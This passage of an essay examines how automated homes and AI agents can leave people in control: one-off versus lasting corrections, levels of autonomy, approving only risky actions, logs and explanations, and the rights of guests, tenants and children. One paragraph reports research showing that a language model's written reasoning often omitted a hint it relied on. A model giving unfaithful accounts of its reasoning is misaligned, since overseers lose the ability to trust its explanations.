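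The 15 people who tried the system found it less mentally demanding than existing ones. This way of learning works well when a correction expresses a lasting preference, but not when it meets a temporary need. When the Nest owner cooled his house for his pregnant daughter, a fan that learned this way would have learned the wrong preference, as his thermostat did.

A simple fix would be to offer two kinds of correction, "just for now" and "from now on", and to treat every correction as the first kind unless the user chooses the second. The system would learn more slowly, and some people would have to repeat themselves. That seems acceptable, because people could then turn down the heating without changing what the system does in future.

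No override helps someone who has not noticed the change or cannot reach the controls.

### Choosing how much the house decides

Ball and Callaghan (2012), in *Explorations of Autonomy*, let occupants choose among four settings for how much the software could do. They tried this in the iSpace, a two-bedroom test flat at the University of Essex, where the software followed rules such as "if the room is occupied, turn on the lights".

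| Level of autonomy | Who creates a rule | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The software, by watching the occupant | When the software is confident enough |
| High | The software, by watching the occupant | When the occupant has confirmed it |
| Low | The occupant, with suggestions on request | At once |
| None | The occupant alone | At once |

An online survey and trials in the flat showed that people wanted different levels for different devices. Many would let software run the lights and air conditioning, where mistakes hardly matter, but were wary of letting it run the curtains, which might open at an embarrassing moment. Participants worried much less about losing control at the high level than at the full one, because the software "put it in writing first". Some expected its constant requests for confirmation to become annoying. Ball and Callaghan don't report how many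 people held each view, so their findings show the range of opinions better than how common each one was.

The researchers also reproduce an older ten-step scale of automation. At step five, the computer acts only if a person approves. At step six, it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time. If the woman with the chest infection had not answered, a heating system that needed approval to turn the heat down would have kept her bedroom warm, while one that merely allowed a veto would still have let it go cold. But requiring approval could harm her too, if a cold night called for more heat and the system waited for her permission. When nobody answers, the system should therefore use whichever setting is safer.

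### Asking only about risky actions

A system can also ask fewer questions by asking only when something could go wrong. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, tested this with 450 people in the United States, using a chat agent rather than a smart home. Participants first gave real personal information, including things they did not want certain people to know. The agent then wrote messages on their behalf in a simulated work meeting or a family discussion about a trip.

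A third of the participants had to approve every message, and another third could only watch. For the rest, the agent sent messages by itself but waited for approval when a second language model detected something sensitive. The researchers also varied how much personal information the agent could use, which made nine groups of about 50.

People who had to approve only the risky messages felt more in control than people who had to approve every message, rating their control 0.48 points higher (plausible range 0.09 to 0.84). They also worried less about privacy and trusted the agent more. Zhang and colleagues suggest that constant approval tires people and makes them feel that the system has unloaded its work onto them.

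The evidence that asking people only about risky messages helps them catch mistakes is much weaker than the evidence that it makes them feel in control. With this approach, 68 per cent of participants recognised that the agent had disclosed something sensitive, compared with 62 per cent of those who approved everything and 58 per cent of those who only watched. These rates average 62.7 per cent, the figure Zhang and colleagues give for participants whose agent could use all their information, so each rate probably describes one group of about 50. The gap between 68 and 62 per cent would then be three people, which could easily be chance.

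The detector also missed 61 disclosures in 2,250 messages, about one in six of the messages that disclosed something, and raised only three false alarms. When it missed a disclosure, people in the risk-based group got no chance to stop the message. If people who check every message would stop 60 of every 100 disclosures, people who see only the messages this detector flags would have to stop about 72 of every 100 disclosures they see to do equally well.

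In a home, the detector would also have to recognise harm that builds up slowly. A program that checked each action separately would never have flagged the small daily drops in temperature that chilled the resident's bedroom. The detector would have to measure the total change since somebody last deliberately chose a temperature.

### What, why and for whom

Being able to approve an action is of little use to people who cannot tell its purpose. In *Breaching the future*, Nilsson, Crabtree and colleagues (2019) held two workshops with 32 participants to find out what people would want to know. Twenty were University of Nottingham employees who were offered free pizza to take part, and twelve were attending a technology festival.

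The researchers showed participants slides about a man called Donald, whose home is automated. In the cheerful version, it keeps him comfortable and his fridge full. In the gloomy one, windows open for no apparent reason, the lights go off while he is using them, and the house sends his old car away for recycling to reduce his carbon footprint. The participants were enthusiastic at first and dismissed the problems as temporary faults, but their doubts grew when they imagined living there.

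They wanted a house to tell them, before or while it acted, what it was doing, why, and on whose behalf. They did not expect to understand its inner workings, any more than they understood those of a gas boiler. "On whose behalf" mattered because a house might order a spare part that suited the manufacturer better than the owner. One man said that "the most important thing on a machine is the off button", but others pointed out that nobody should switch a car off at 70 miles an hour. One suggested a sliding scale of smartness instead.

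The participants were discussing an imaginary house, and most of them knew a lot about technology. Still, their demands are modest, and a learning thermostat with a small screen could meet most of them.

The screen would help only if what it showed were true. A log that a program writes as it acts can be exact, and could have shown the Alexa Plus user why the light had come on. An explanation that a language model writes when asked is less reliable. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put hints about the answers into test questions and read the models' written reasoning. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet relied on a hint, the hint appeared in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better. A manufacturer could check an explanation by changing the supposed cause. For example, if the heating was supposedly turned down because everyone was out, the system should not turn it down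 when someone is in.

An accurate log can also be useless if it consists of numbers that few residents would know how to dispute, like the estimates in Mozer's house. A log entry such as "Dimmed because you did not turn the light up on the last six visits" would give them a reason they could correct.

### Slower learning and larger steps

A system that needs more evidence before it changes its behaviour gives people longer to intervene. In an example from Ball and Callaghan, a new rule starts with a confidence of 0.1, gains 0.1 each time the occupant repeats the action, and takes effect at 0.9, on the ninth occasion. A rule learned during a daughter's three-day visit would reach about 0.3 and then gradually fade. At the high level of autonomy, the software cannot raise its own confidence above 0.75 without asking.

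One weakness of the scheme is that each use of an active rule raises its confidence, so a bad rule becomes more firmly established if nobody corrects it. The scheme therefore again treats silence as consent. The researchers also did not test whether these particular thresholds help people notice anything.

Slowness can also backfire, because people get used to small changes. It helps if a system learns a habit slowly but makes the resulting changes all at once, so that people notice. A heating system, for example, could hold its changes until the first of the month and make them then, with a notice. People would object more often and the system would save less gas, but a manufacturer that wanted to know what its customers preferred should accept that.

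A limit on total change would protect people who still noticed nothing. The formal version of this idea, bounded influence, needs a baseline, which is usually hard to define. For a thermostat, the last temperature someone deliberately set is a reasonable baseline. The system might be allowed to move one degree from that setting before needing someone's approval to go further.

### People who never chose the system

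All these remedies give control to whoever has the password. Guests, children, tenants and people whose partner set up the system also live with it, but they may not have the password.

Some participants in the Essex studies wanted to reduce the software's autonomy when visitors came, because they thought their own rules might be unsuitable in company and did not want the system to learn from what their guests did. Another participant liked the idea of self-learning software because it could help to "keep an eye on how much TV the kids are watching", though the children might have disagreed. In the Nottingham workshops, participants worried that children would have too much control. One imagined a five-year-old calling out for chocolate and popcorn and the house ordering them, and another replied that the system should know who would pay.

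In 2018 the *New York Times* reported that abusive partners were using internet-connected thermostats, locks and lights to harass women from a distance. In such a home, a more detailed log or a more powerful override could make the abuse easier.

It therefore makes sense to divide the rights instead of giving them all to one account. Anyone in a room could change its light and temperature, only the person who pays could approve purchases, and no adult could read a log of another's movements without permission. People would still disagree, since a temperature that suits one person may be too cold for another, but both would at least be able to change it.

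Tenants have even less choice. One of the Nottingham participants remarked that social landlords already put solar panels on roofs without asking. Few tenants who dislike their landlord's heating software would find it practical to move out. For shared rooms, residents could meet to vote on settings, such as whether the lights should dim at half past nine, and post the result on the wall. That would restore the first of the lost chances Brownsword describes, and residents who lost the vote would know which decision to complain about.

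### The objection to being asked

People buy automated homes so that they do not have to run them, and a home that asks permission for everything defeats that purpose. One of the Nottingham participants said he would be angry if a system asked whether he had bought carrots while he was carrying fifteen shopping bags, and the felt-control results support him. Tired people may also approve requests without reading them, in which case the manufacturer's record of their consent would mean very little.

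The best approach is to ask people to set limits and let the system take most individual actions without asking. A heating system that makes 30 small changes a day makes about 11,000 a year. Nobody could consider them all, but a household could spend ten minutes each autumn deciding how cold the bedrooms may get, how much the heating may cost and which rooms the system must not adjust. The system would then contact the household only when it reached one of those limits. This is close to the direct debit that one of Seymour and colleagues' interviewees had in mind.

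Letting people set limits works less well when they cannot foresee what they will need to limit. Few households would think to forbid heating a radiator in bursts that make it bang. The grandmother's family would not have thought to protect the local news either, and television programmes have no obvious equivalent of a minimum temperature. A permanent button on the opening screen that lists whatever the software has removed would help her more. But the button would take up one of the twelve places, and most viewers would never press it.
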